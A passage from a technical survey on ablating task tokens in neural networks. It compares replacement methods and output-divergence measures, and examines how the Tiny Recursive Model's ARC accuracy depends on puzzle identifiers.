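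For internal components, *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes zeroing as more aggressive than substituting an average. Because all components share the residual stream, zeroing one that is irrelevant to the task can still push relevant ones off-distribution. In the paper's experiments, a submodel had to keep more components to perform well when the rest were zeroed than when they were replaced with averages.

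Replacing the token with the average of the task embeddings is gentler because it keeps *m*. This tests how the model behaves when the slot looks like a task token in general but specifies no task. The resulting behaviour need not be a compromise between the tasks. In the earlier example, the two task tokens receive 90% and 10% of a head's attention. Their raw scores are equal and opposite, so, ignoring normalisation, the average embedding has a raw score of 0 and receives 50%, which doesn't occur under either task. Similarly, a neuron that is on under one task and off under the other may end up half on.

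The length of the average embedding also depends on the number of tasks, $K$. If the embeddings had equal length and were at right angles to each other, their average would be $1/\sqrt{K}$ times as long as each one. That is 41% for six tasks and 0.1% for a million. For a table as large as the Tiny Recursive Model's, the average could be close to zero unless the embeddings share a substantial component. A normalisation step would then scale a near-zero average back up to full length.

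### Lost information and misleading input

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. It removes information that the rest of the network needed, and it may also insert false information, which they call "spoofing". The false information can make the network process the input as if it were a different one, or it can conflict with information from other components and produce activations unlike any in training. A researcher measuring a component's importance usually cares only about the lost information.

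Their remedy is to search for the least harmful constant. With the model's weights frozen, they train a replacement *a* to minimise the average loss relative to the original model's predictions:

$$a^* = \underset{a}{\text{argmin}}\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(M_a(x),\, M(x))\big]$$

Here $M$ is the original model and $M_a$ is the same model with the token replaced by the constant $a$. No replacement chosen independently of the input has a lower expected loss than $a^*$, because a random replacement's expected loss is an average over fixed replacements, and none of those has a lower loss than $a^*$. If a zero vector increases the loss more than $a^*$ does, the excess must come from spoofing, because both remove the same information.

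Li and Janson tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median attention head or feed-forward block, replacing the output with the optimal constant raised the loss 11.1% as much as replacing it with zero, 33.0% as much as using the mean, and 17.7% as much as using the value from a random other input. So most of a typical component's apparent importance under these older methods came from the replacement.

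The method also works on input embeddings. In a test of factual recall in GPT-2-XL, Li and Janson replaced the embeddings of the words that name the subject with a trained constant, and the average probability of the correct answer fell from 30.6% to 8.7%. When they instead added random noise to the embeddings, as earlier work had done, the probability fell only to 12.3%. Noise leaves part of the original vector in place, so it does not remove all the information.

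For a task token, the equivalent is a blank vector trained for the task position. The training examples have to come from all the tasks. If they were all requests for Spanish, the best vector would be the Spanish token's embedding, and the ablation would appear to do no damage. A heavily unbalanced mixture could similarly pull the vector towards the most common task.

Losing the task information alone need not raise the loss over the whole output by more than $\ln K$ for *K* tasks, which is 0.69 for two tasks and 1.79 for six. A predictor that does not know the task can stay within this limit by averaging the *K* output distributions that the model gives under the different task tokens. The average gives every output at least 1/*K* of the probability that the model gives it with the correct token. If an ablation raises the loss by more than $\ln K$, missing information cannot be the whole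 explanation. A trained blank may still exceed the limit, because a model that always had a task token never learned to spread probability across tasks, and possibly no vector can make it do so. Li and Janson likewise acknowledge that their method does not remove spoofing entirely.

### Random tokens and chosen swaps

Replacing the token with that of a randomly drawn task tests whether the model needs the correct token or just any valid one. The draw can include or exclude the correct token, and reports should state which. With six tasks, a uniform draw from all of them picks the correct token one time in six, which makes the measured effect smaller. Excluding the correct token gives a cleaner contrast, but the replacement then depends on the true task, so Li and Janson's guarantee about the best constant no longer applies.

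Replacing a task token with another valid one can produce a combination of token and content that did not occur in training. In Li and McClelland's design, every sequence appears under all six tasks, so a swap always produces a kind of input that the model was trained on. But a puzzle number belongs to one puzzle, so a swap pairs it with grids that it never accompanied in training. In a translation model, a swap may produce a language pair that was absent from the training data.

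A swap replaces the token's information with wrong information, so the loss can rise far above $\ln K$. If the reference answer is in French and the token now means Spanish, a model that follows the token perfectly will score very badly. The size of this loss therefore doesn't measure how much information the token held.

When the researcher chooses the new task, they can test the prediction that the output will be correct for that task. General damage could make a translation worse, but it is unlikely to produce a good translation into the language of the new tag. A successful swap to a chosen task is therefore the strongest evidence of task dependence among these replacements.

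An unsuccessful swap is harder to interpret, because the content may also indicate the task. In *STAPLE*, Sadhukhan, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested a related kind of look-up vector. They added tables of learned vectors, with one vector per vocabulary token, to 12 of the 16 layers of the language model OLMo-2 1B. When they asked the model for the maximum of five numbers but replaced the table entries for "maximum" with those for "minimum", it gave the smallest number a probability of 0.93. When the prompt also included four correct worked examples, the model gave the largest number a probability of 0.97 despite the swap.

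### Comparing zeroing with swapping

Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, compared the two operations on the same internal components, using Interchange-Group Sobol Decomposition. They ran GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-1.5B on 500 pairs of prompts for each of three tasks. For each pair, they replaced the output of one attention layer or feed-forward block at the last position, either with zeros or with the same component's output on the other prompt. They paired prompts that were similar in difficulty and in how much each layer contributed, so that the other prompt's output would be a plausible replacement. They measured the mean squared change in the model's preference for the correct answer over a wrong one, divided by twice the variance of that preference.

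In factual recall, swapping the output of GPT-2 small's first feed-forward block scored 2.31 times as high as zeroing it. The new method ranked this block first of 24 components, whereas zero ablation ranked it ninth and two other standard methods ranked it 11th and 13th. However, when the task was to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John, zeroing the block's output was more disruptive than swapping it.

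Most of the ratio of 2.31 would be expected even if wrong content caused no special disruption. Suppose a component writes +1 or −1 with equal probability. Zeroing always changes its output by 1, so the mean squared change is 1. An independently drawn replacement changes it by 0 half the time and by 2 the other half, so the mean squared change is 2. A component that carries only varying content should therefore give a ratio of 2, and Guo and colleagues' theory gives the same figure. The ratio is lower if the component also writes a fixed part, because zeroing removes that part and replacement does not.

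This carries over to task tokens, with *m* as the fixed part and $d_t$ as the varying part. If zeroing the token ruins the output but swapping it for another task's token changes little, the model probably needs some token in the slot but doesn't depend on which task it specifies. If a swap changes the output more than substituting the average embedding does, that is partly because the swap moves the embedding farther. With two tasks, the other task's embedding is twice as far from the correct one as the average is.

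The choice of donor also determines what a swap tests. When Guo and colleagues used donor prompts that differed in both subject and relation, the first feed-forward block scored 0.214. It scored 0.172 when the donor had the same subject and 0.081 when it had the same relation, so the block mainly carried information about the relation. A similar test on Whisper's prompt could swap the language token and the translation token one at a time.

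### Test-time removal and retraining

None of these replacements shows how well a model would have performed if it had been trained without the token. Sadhukhan and colleagues report results both for removing a component at test time and for training without it. With all 12 of its added tables, their model averaged 45.59 on ten benchmarks. The average fell to 41.28 when they removed the last four tables at test time, to 36.94 without the last eight, and to 32.17 without any. A version of OLMo-2 1B that received the same amount of further training without tables scored 44.39. The tables therefore appear to add 13.42 points when judged by test-time removal, but 1.20 when judged against the model trained without them.

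Sadhukhan and colleagues attribute the weak performance after removal to the remaining weights, which had adapted to the tables. Every table entry was zero when the additional training began, so removing the tables then would have had no effect. By the end, removing them restored the original architecture but hurt performance. The tables supply a vector for every token, not just task tokens, but the weights around a task token can adapt to it in the same way.

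A developer can prepare for the comparison by randomly replacing the task token with a learned blank during training, in perhaps one example in ten, while leaving the target answer unchanged. To keep the loss low on those examples, the model has to infer the task from the content where it can and spread its probability over the plausible tasks where it can't. Because the model has already seen the blank in that position during training, the difference in test performance between the blank and the correct token is a fair estimate of what task identity adds for that model.

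The start-token experiments by Barbero and colleagues give some indirect support for this, since removing the token did almost no harm in models whose training sequences did not always begin with it. In one such model, the share of sink heads fell from 83.33% to 50.24%, but the loss rose only from 2.67 to 2.68.

Token dropout encourages a model to infer the task from the content, so it may depend on the token less than a model that always had one. If the blank appears too rarely in training, the model may not learn to handle it well. Even with enough exposure, running the model on the blank only approximates a model trained entirely without task tokens, because the same weights have to work with and without the token. Token dropout also can't help with a published checkpoint that was trained without blanks. A researcher can still train a constant replacement for the token with the weights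 frozen, but has to allow for the fact that the model never learned to hedge when the task is unclear.

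## Measuring how far the outputs move

After replacing the task token, a researcher can compare two output distributions for the same input, one with the correct token and one with the replacement. Output divergence measures how far apart they are. Several measures are in common use, and they can give conflicting results for the same ablation, largely because some reflect only the size of the change while others also reflect what the model does instead.

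### Divergence between two distributions

Consider a model with two tasks and two possible outputs. For some input it gives $P_A = (0.9, 0.1)$ under task A and $P_B = (0.1, 0.9)$ under task B. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from A to B is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_A \,\|\, P_B) = \sum_y P_A(y) \ln \frac{P_A(y)}{P_B(y)} = 0.9 \ln 9 + 0.1 \ln \tfrac{1}{9} = 1.76 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms. The formula gives the average, over outputs drawn from $P_A$, of the log of how many times more probable each output is under A than under B. The result is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

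The order of the distributions usually matters. The divergence from $P_A$ to an even mixture of the two tasks, $(0.5, 0.5)$, is 0.37 nats, but the divergence from the mixture to $P_A$ is 0.51 nats. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, measure the divergence from the intact run's outputs to the altered run's, which is also a sensible convention for task tokens.

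KL is very sensitive to outputs that become extremely unlikely. If an ablated run gives task A's preferred output a probability of 0.001, the divergence from $P_A$ is 5.89 nats. At a probability of 0.000001, it is 12.11 nats, though few users would notice the difference. KL also covers the whole vocabulary, so it rises even when an ablation only shifts probability between two spellings of the same answer.

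Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

$$\text{TV}(P_A, P_B) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_y |P_A(y) - P_B(y)| = 0.8$$

Total variation runs from 0 to 1. If it is 0.8, someone who saw one output and had to guess which of two equally likely tasks produced it could be right $(1 + 0.8)/2 = 90\%$ of the time. Total variation is a poor guide to changes in rare outputs. In the ablation that doubled the KL divergence, it rises only from 0.899 to 0.900.

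The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of the KL divergences from each distribution to their even mixture. Both are 0.37 here, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence is also 0.37. It does not depend on the order of the distributions and never exceeds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Its square root satisfies the triangle inequality, as Martins, Aguiar and Figueiredo (2008) note in *Nonextensive Generalizations of the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, so the square root behaves like an ordinary distance.

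Jensen–Shannon divergence is at most total variation times $\ln 2$, or 0.55 in the example, so a small total variation guarantees a small Jensen–Shannon divergence. *The Differential Entropy of Mixtures* (2018) gives a new proof of this classical bound. There is no such guarantee for KL divergence. However, a small KL divergence does guarantee a small total variation, because Pinsker's inequality limits total variation to at most $\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}/2}$.

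### Logit difference and accuracy

Before the final softmax, the model computes a score for each token, called a logit. The difference between two tokens' logits is the log of the ratio of their probabilities. In the example, this difference is $\ln 9 = 2.20$ under task A and −2.20 under task B.

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) trust logit difference most when several measures disagree. Activation patching means copying an internal activation from one run of a model into another, and it needs a measure that can detect partial effects. Components add their contributions to the residual stream, so they tend to shift logits by fixed amounts. A shift of 2 in one logit can raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting probability.

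Logit difference can also give a false positive, because indiscriminate damage pulls the output towards a uniform distribution, which changes the difference. For a task token, damage that made both outputs equally likely would move the logit difference from 2.20 to 0, halfway to task B's value, even though the model would be no closer to performing task B in any useful sense.

Change in accuracy is the fraction of correct answers with the token minus the fraction without it. It is easy to understand, but it depends on a threshold. An ablation that turns $P_A$ into $(0.51, 0.49)$ leaves the top answer unchanged, while one that turns $P_A$ into $(0.49, 0.51)$ makes the top answer wrong. The KL divergences are almost the same, at 0.35 and 0.38.

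*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) argues for measuring the proportional fall in logit difference rather than the fraction of predictions flipped. In its test sentences, the average logit difference is about 3.5, which makes the correct name about 33 times as likely as the wrong one. Halving the difference would still leave the correct name almost six times as likely, so a typical prediction would not flip.

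The choice of metric can change a study's findings. Zhang and Nanda looked for attention heads in GPT-2 small that earlier work had identified as relevant to a name-completion task. When they corrupted the prompts by swapping names, logit difference and KL divergence both detected the two heads known to work against the correct answer, but probability detected only one.

### The mutual information between task and output

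Suppose someone picks task *t* with probability $\pi_t$, runs the model on a fixed input *x* and looks at the output. Write $P_t(y)$ for the output distribution under task *t*, and $M$ for the mixture over tasks:

$$M(y) = \sum_t \pi_t P_t(y)$$

The mutual information between task and output compares their joint probability with the product of their separate probabilities:

$$I(T;Y \mid x) = \sum_t \sum_y \pi_t P_t(y) \ln \frac{\pi_t P_t(y)}{\pi_t M(y)}$$

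The factor $\pi_t$ cancels inside the logarithm, which leaves

$$I(T;Y \mid x) = \sum_t \pi_t \, D_{\text{KL}}(P_t \,\|\, M)$$

The average KL divergence from each task's output to the mixture equals the mutual information between task and output. Martins and colleagues call this the Jensen–Shannon divergence with weights $\pi_t$. With two equally likely tasks, it is the ordinary Jensen–Shannon divergence.

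Mutual information is also the amount by which the output reduces uncertainty about the task, so it cannot exceed the initial uncertainty. For *K* equally likely tasks, this maximum is $\ln K$, which is also the earlier limit on the loss from missing task information. In the example, the initial uncertainty is 0.693 nats. Seeing the output makes the odds nine to one for one of the tasks, which lowers the uncertainty to 0.325 nats. The reduction is 0.368 nats, which matches the earlier figure of 0.37 and is 53% of the maximum.

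Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, use the same construction for question answering. They put a sentence of context before a question, measure the KL divergence from the resulting answer distribution to the average distribution over contexts, and call this the context's persuasion score. The average score over contexts is the mutual information between context and answer. The mathematics is the same if a task token replaces the context.

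To compute this quantity, the researcher runs the input once with each valid task token and averages the outputs to get $M$, so no run uses a blank that the model has never encountered. If a model has nearly a million puzzle tokens, the researcher would need to sample them. An estimate from 100 equally weighted tokens cannot exceed $\ln 100 = 4.6$ nats, while the limit for a million is 13.8 nats.

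### Divergence from an ablated run

Researchers more often compare each task's output with that of an ablated run, $R$. Assume that a blank replaces the only thing that identifies the task, so that $R$ is the same whichever task was correct. Splitting the logarithm of $P_t/R$ into $\ln(P_t/M) + \ln(M/R)$ and averaging gives

$$\sum_t \pi_t\, D_{\text{KL}}(P_t \,\|\, R) = I(T;Y \mid x) + D_{\text{KL}}(M \,\|\, R)$$

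The average divergence is smallest when the reference $R$ equals the mixture, and any other reference raises the average by the KL divergence from the mixture to that reference. This result is standard, and *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026), a paper on decision theory, uses it to write mutual information as a minimum.

For an ablation, the mutual information measures task dependence in the intact model, and the added term measures how far the ablated model's output is from the intact model's average output across tasks. If the blank produces $(0.5, 0.5)$ in the example, the average divergence is 0.37 nats, all of it mutual information. If the blank produces $(0.01, 0.99)$, the average divergence rises to 1.98 nats. The intact model has not changed, so the mutual information is still 0.37 nats, and the other 1.61 arise because the blank run puts nearly all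 its probability on one output.

The added term has no upper limit. It is infinite if $R$ gives zero probability to an output that some task can produce. A softmax never gives exactly zero, so the value for a real model is finite, but it can be very large if the ablated model gives such an output a probability near zero.

### Doing the other task or breaking down

Swapping in another task's token can also produce a large divergence without making the model perform that task. Suppose the possible outputs are task A's correct answer, task B's correct answer, and something else. With token A, the model gives them probabilities of $(0.9, 0.05, 0.05)$. With token B, it might give $(0.05, 0.9, 0.05)$ and so perform task B, or it might give $(0.05, 0.05, 0.9)$ and produce nonsense.

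| Measure | Model performs task B | Model breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| KL from the correct-token run | 2.46 | 2.46 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Total variation | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Task A's answer is the top output | no | no |
| Logit difference, A minus B (2.89 before the swap) | −2.89 | 0 |
| Task B's answer is the top output | yes | no |

The three divergences and accuracy on task A are the same in both cases. Logit difference distinguishes them here, but a negative value does not prove success either. An output of $(0.01, 0.05, 0.94)$ gives a logit difference of −1.6 even though task B's answer has a probability of only 5%.

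The swap success rate addresses this directly. For *N* inputs $x_i$ from task A, it is the fraction for which the model gives task B's correct answer when it receives token B:

$$S_{A \to B} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}(x_i, t_B) = y_B(x_i)\big]$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer, $y_B$ is the correct answer for task B, and the bracket equals 1 when they match and 0 otherwise. A high rate is good evidence of task dependence but not of internal routing, as with the chosen swaps described earlier.

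Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism of KL in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, that it does not show whether a change brings the model closer to a particular answer. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model 500 questions about official languages, each after a false statement such as "The official language of Brazil is French," and sorted its answers into the one in the statement, the model's original one, and anything else. Answers after a token swap can be sorted the same way. If the model keeps giving task A's answer, the content has probably overridden the token, or the model never depended on the token. Answers that fit neither task suggest a breakdown.

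Du and colleagues' results show that the size of a change can be only loosely related to its direction. Across 122 question topics, they compared contexts whose answer the model adopted with contexts that left its original answer in place. The successful contexts had significantly higher persuasion scores in 59% of cases for open questions, but in only 34% for yes-or-no questions.

If there are only two possible answers, a model that guesses will have a swap success rate of about 50%. Inputs on which both tasks have the same answer should not count. A model may also attempt task B and get it wrong, so the swap success rate should be compared with the model's normal accuracy on task B. If that accuracy is 60%, a swap success rate of 60% is as high as one could reasonably expect. When the two tasks have different inputs, a gap between the two rates shows how much the unfamiliar pairing of token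 and content matters.

Because the rate depends on the top answer, it misses partial shifts. Nguyen and colleagues' simplest score captures these by measuring the change in the target answer's probability. For the swap in the table, this score is 0.85 if the model performs task B and 0 if it breaks down. They found contexts with high scores that did not change the model's top answer to the target. A more general version, which could be useful for tasks with numerical answers, gives partial credit for near misses. If the target is a film rating of 9, an answer of 7 counts as closer than an answer of 3.

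### Scoring whole sequences

Most outputs are longer than one token, and a researcher has to decide which preceding tokens the model sees when scoring each new one. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, defines two measures for this. He developed them to study which connections inside a model matter for a task, but they apply equally to an ablated task token. Write $P$ for the intact model, $Q$ for the ablated one and $y^*$ for the reference answer. The next-token measure gives both models the correct answer so far and adds up the divergences at each position:

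$$\text{NextToken}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(y_i \mid x, y^*_{<i}) \,\|\, Q(y_i \mid x, y^*_{<i})\big)$$

The joint-token measure compares the distributions over complete outputs. It breaks down into a similar sum, except that the preceding tokens come from the intact model's own outputs:

$$\text{JointToken}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<i} \sim P}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) \,\|\, Q(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\big)\Big]$$

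Suppose an intact model starts a Spanish greeting with "Hola" 60% of the time and "Buenas" 40% of the time, and the reference answer starts with "Hola". Suppose the ablation does not change the model's distribution over the second token after "Hola", but causes a divergence of 2 nats after "Buenas". The second position then adds nothing to the next-token measure and $0.4 \times 2 = 0.8$ nats to the joint-token measure.

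The next-token measure can be computed exactly with one pass of each model over the reference answer. The joint measure takes much more compute because the number of possible prefixes grows quickly with length, and Sun notes that it requires approximation. One option is to sample complete outputs from the intact model and average $\ln P(y) - \ln Q(y)$.

A correct prefix can reveal the task. After "Hola, ¿cómo", a translation model with a French tag may well continue in Spanish, because the preceding words are Spanish. Swapping the tag might then cause a divergence of 1.76 nats at the first token and 0.05 at each of the next nine. The average would be only 0.22 nats per token, even if the model would have written the whole sentence in French without the supplied prefix. Reporting the divergence by position shows that it is concentrated at the first token.

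The joint measure does not solve the problem, because its prefixes come from the intact model, which is also writing Spanish. To measure swap success on sequences, a researcher has to use free generation, letting the ablated model produce its own output from the beginning, and then score the result. For tasks with one right answer, an exact match is enough. Translation allows many good answers, so the scoring has to check both the language and the quality.

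The limit of $\ln K$ applies to complete outputs of any length, because an output cannot carry more information about the task than is needed to identify it. The limit does not apply to a sum of next-token divergences on a fixed prefix. If two tasks differ by 0.37 nats from their even mixture at each of ten positions, the sum is 3.7 nats, more than five times $\ln 2$. The sum counts the same information repeatedly because the tasks are weighted evenly at every position, instead of being reweighted using the earlier tokens.

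### Baselines that give a number meaning

Whether a divergence of 0.5 nats is large depends on how much the model's output moves for unimportant reasons. One baseline is the divergence caused by an irrelevant change of the same size. If the embeddings of two task tokens are a distance *d* apart, the researcher can move the embedding of an uninformative token by *d*, or move the task token's own embedding by *d* in a random direction. The second option keeps the position the same, which matters if the token serves as an attention sink.

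Du and colleagues similarly compared contexts that mentioned the subject of the question with contexts that did not. The relevant contexts had significantly higher average persuasion scores for 95–100% of open questions and 83–100% of yes-or-no questions, depending on the model. Including irrelevant contexts helps show how much of the score comes from simply adding a sentence.

Paraphrasing the input gives another baseline. The correct answer stays the same, so any movement in the output shows the model's sensitivity to wording. Du and colleagues phrased each question in two ways and found that their scores hardly varied between phrasings for yes-or-no questions but varied a good deal for open ones. If a paraphrase moves the output as far as swapping the task token does, the divergence caused by the swap is weak evidence of task dependence.

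Repeating the measurement with several random seeds shows how much it depends on the sample. Du and colleagues used three seeds, each producing a different set of contexts, and the scores varied little between them. Guo and colleagues resampled their matched prompts 1,000 times to put 95% intervals around their estimates. To support a claim about a type of model rather than a single checkpoint, a researcher also needs several models trained from different random starting points.

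Guo and colleagues divide the mean squared change by twice the variance, so two unrelated prompts would score 1 on average. They treat a score above 1 as a warning that the intervention has pushed the model outside its normal range. This threshold would need adjusting for task tokens. If two equally common tasks have opposite logit differences, a swap that always reverses the sign scores 2, even though the model is working correctly.

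Results also need to be broken down by task and by input. A swap that moves every output by 1 nat has the same average effect as one that moves a tenth of them by 10 nats and the rest not at all. The direction of the swap may also matter, since token B could switch the model to task B on task A's inputs while token A has no effect on task B's inputs. Six tasks give 30 ordered pairs of tasks, which fit in a table.

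Pooling outputs across inputs before comparing tasks can completely hide task dependence. Suppose one task is to copy a binary digit, the other is to flip it, and half the inputs are zeros. Under either task, half the outputs are zeros and half are ones, so the divergence between the pooled distributions is zero even though swapping the task token changes every answer. Computing the Jensen–Shannon divergence for each input and then averaging gives $\ln 2$, its maximum value.

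## Puzzle identifiers in recursive models: a case of total dependence

In a December 2025 experiment, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) solved 40% of 400 ARC puzzles when given the correct puzzle numbers and none when given wrong ones, so its accuracy depended entirely on the task token. But much of this result was predictable from the way these models learn a puzzle's rule.

### How the models use a puzzle number

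TRM is a simplified version of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which Wang, Li and colleagues introduced in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025). HRM has 27 million parameters in two transformer modules, one of which updates its state several times for each update of the other. TRM replaces both modules with a single two-layer network, *f*. It keeps a current answer *y* and a working state *z*, and it alternates between two kinds of update, where *x* is the embedded input:

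$$z \leftarrow f(x + y + z), \qquad y \leftarrow f(y + z)$$

In Jolicoeur-Martineau's standard configuration, TRM updates *z* six times and then *y* once. It runs this cycle three times per round, for up to 16 rounds.

The puzzle's learned vector is part of *x*. An ordinary transformer receives its task token once, at the first layer, but TRM adds the same vector at every update of *z*, so replacing the puzzle number alters all of those updates. TRM also has a second task signal, which replacing the puzzle number doesn't change. The same network updates both *z* and *y*, and Jolicoeur-Martineau notes that the presence or absence of *x* specifies which one to update.

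Each vector has 512 numbers, so a table of nearly a million vectors would hold about half a billion numbers, roughly 70 times as many as the network itself. *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) points out that reported parameter counts exclude this table. The same paper counts 3,988 grid pairs in the training data before augmentation, or about four per puzzle, so training fits each vector to only about that many examples.

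### The ablation

Roye-Azar and colleagues ran a public TRM checkpoint on the 400 tasks of the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation set. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, uses this checkpoint as its reference for verifying TRM's score. For each task, the official procedure creates 1,000 augmented versions of the test grid, runs the model on each, reverses the augmentation and takes the most common answer. An answer counts only if every cell is right.

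The model scored 40.00% with the correct puzzle identifiers, and 0.00% with either a single blank identifier for every puzzle or random wrong identifiers. The blank identifier had a trained vector that belonged to none of the evaluation puzzles. Both replacements kept a vector in the task position, so the loss of an attention sink is unlikely to explain the drop. If the tasks are treated as independent, zero successes in 400 suggests a true success rate below about 0.75%.

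Voting accounts for some of the 40%, since a single run on the original grid scored 29.25%. It could also hide a few successes in the ablated runs, because an answer that turns up five times in 1,000 will probably lose the vote. A zero score missed some correct outputs in another of Roye-Azar and colleagues' experiments, where a TRM early in training with heavy augmentation got 0.00% of tasks right on one attempt, but got 1.63% right on at least one of 1,000 attempts. They did not report this more lenient measure for the puzzle-number ablation.

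We also can't tell from the accuracy figures whether the model applied the wrong puzzle's rule or failed to apply any rule. The augmented puzzle numbers would allow a good test. Suppose a puzzle's rule is to slide every block to the right edge. If the whole puzzle is turned a quarter-turn clockwise, the rule becomes sliding every block to the bottom edge, and the turned version has its own number. A researcher could give the model the original grid with the turned version's number. If the model applied the rule that goes with that number, the blocks should end up at the bottom.

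Roye-Azar and colleagues call their account of stored programs and a shared interpreter a "neural hash map over puzzles", after the data structure that returns the value stored under an exact key. This account remains a hypothesis because they analysed the model's behaviour, not its internal representations.

They also found that accuracy was already 38.25% after the first recursion step, compared with 40.50% at the end. This is consistent with the network retrieving a stored rule, but a network that worked out its answer quickly could show the same pattern.

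Later work on HRM has not settled the matter for ARC. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) limits its ARC analysis to linear probes and sparse autoencoders, which describe what activations contain. It leaves out ablation and activation patching because ARC tasks vary so much that the results would be hard to interpret.

### Whether the evaluation puzzles were in the training data

According to Roye-Azar and colleagues, the evaluation puzzle numbers do not overlap with the training numbers, but Shakhvalieva and colleagues report that the model also trains on the demonstration pairs of the evaluation tasks. These accounts are incompatible because each demonstration pair enters training with its puzzle's number, so the evaluation numbers would appear in training too.

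The original HRM paper supports Shakhvalieva and colleagues. Wang and colleagues list the evaluation set's demonstration pairs among their data and put a learnable puzzle token before every example. TRM follows the same protocol. The model card for the checkpoint that Roye-Azar and colleagues tested, *trm arc prize verification*, gives a command that builds the ARC-AGI-1 dataset from the "training", "evaluation" and "concept" subsets.

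The ablation also points to this answer. If the evaluation numbers had been absent from training, training would have put no information about the puzzles into their vectors. The model could then hardly have scored 40% with the correct number and zero with an arbitrary one.

Roye-Azar and colleagues are still right that the test answers did not leak. The model trains on a puzzle's demonstrations, but not on the correct output for its test grid. This protocol is transductive, meaning that the model learns from the same tasks it will be tested on. Wrong puzzle numbers therefore prevent the model from using what it learned about those puzzles in training, so the ablation does not measure how well TRM handles an unfamiliar puzzle.

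An unfamiliar puzzle has no correct identifier until someone trains the model on the puzzle's demonstrations. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) fine-tunes a pre-trained TRM on the demonstration pairs of new competition tasks before the model makes any predictions. *How to Train Your HRM* also treats test-time training as necessary because every task has a new rule.

The protocol can work on puzzles that were never public. In ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, HRM scored 32% on 100 tasks from a hidden set, compared with its claimed 41% on the public set. Training and prediction took a single run of more than nine hours and cost $148.50. ARC Prize considered the drop on the high side of normal variation, and noted that a model overfitted to the public set might have scored 10% or less.

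### What the collapse adds to the design

If a test grid contains one blue square, the rule might be to recolour the square, move it or draw a line from it to the edge. The vector is TRM's only link to the demonstrations. Without the right one, even an ideal solver would have to guess the rule from the test grid, so a large drop in accuracy was inevitable.

A drop to zero was less certain. Grids from the same puzzle often have the same colours and similar shapes. Because the model had trained on other grids from each evaluation puzzle, it could have learned to recognise the puzzle from the grid and apply the rule without the number. TRM apparently could not do this. Training did little to encourage it, since the correct number was always available.

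The blank tests such a fallback better than a random number does, because a random number also supplies a wrong rule. The test is still imperfect, because the model was not trained to solve these puzzles with the blank.

The collapse is also poor evidence for the hash-map hypothesis, because we would expect nearly the same score whether the vector activated different neurons for different puzzles or served as data for one shared computation.

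### What the vector and the network each contribute

ARC Prize's experiments on HRM give some idea of how much the puzzles share. HRM normally trains on 960 tasks: 400 from the ARC training set, 160 from the related ConceptARC collection, and the demonstrations of the 400 evaluation tasks. When ARC Prize trained it on the evaluation tasks alone, two-attempt accuracy fell from 41% to 31%. ARC Prize concluded that most of the performance comes from training on the tasks used in the evaluation.

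The remaining ten points don't fit a literal hash map, in which adding entries does not improve the others. The other 560 tasks have their own vectors, which the model never looks up during evaluation, so any benefit from those tasks must reach the evaluation puzzles through the shared network. Training on them either improves how the network runs the stored rules or helps it learn better vectors for the evaluation puzzles. The "shared interpreter" half of Roye-Azar and colleagues' hypothesis fits the result better, at least if HRM and TRM work in similar ways.

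Even when trained only on the evaluation tasks, HRM could transfer what it learned from one task to another. ARC Prize suggested training a separate model for each task to remove this effect, but did not have time to try it. They guessed that accuracy would fall to about 21%, the score of an earlier system that trains on one task at a time.

The architecture seems to matter much less than the puzzle number. When ARC Prize replaced HRM with an ordinary transformer of similar size and kept the rest of the training procedure, accuracy came within about five percentage points of HRM's. This comparison involved retraining, so its result can't be compared directly with that of the puzzle-number ablation, but it suggests that much of HRM's accuracy comes from the training procedure.

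Puzzle identifiers also restrict the model at test time to the augmented versions of each puzzle it saw in training. Each identifier combines a code for the task with a code for the augmentation, so a new rotation or colouring of a familiar puzzle has no trained vector. ARC Prize could therefore remove augmented versions from the vote but not add new ones.

### Models that read the demonstrations

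An alternative is to show the model the demonstrations instead of the puzzle number. HRM's developers told ARC Prize that they had compared the two approaches in earlier versions. They said that demonstrations worked well with larger ARC-like datasets, but puzzle vectors worked significantly better with the small amount of data in ARC. ARC Prize did not repeat the comparison.

*BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-million-parameter model that reads the demonstration pairs one after another, updating a recurrent memory as it goes. It then works on the test grid with its weights unchanged. It was trained without task identifiers or the demonstrations of evaluation tasks. With two attempts per task, it solved 118 of the 400 public evaluation tasks, or 29.5%.

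TRM scores 44.6% with two attempts, but the gap between it and BDH-CQ doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by removing puzzle identifiers, because the models differ in other ways. BDH-CQ is a different and much larger network, trained on a broader mixture of ARC-style data, and it isn't trained on the evaluation puzzles before the test.

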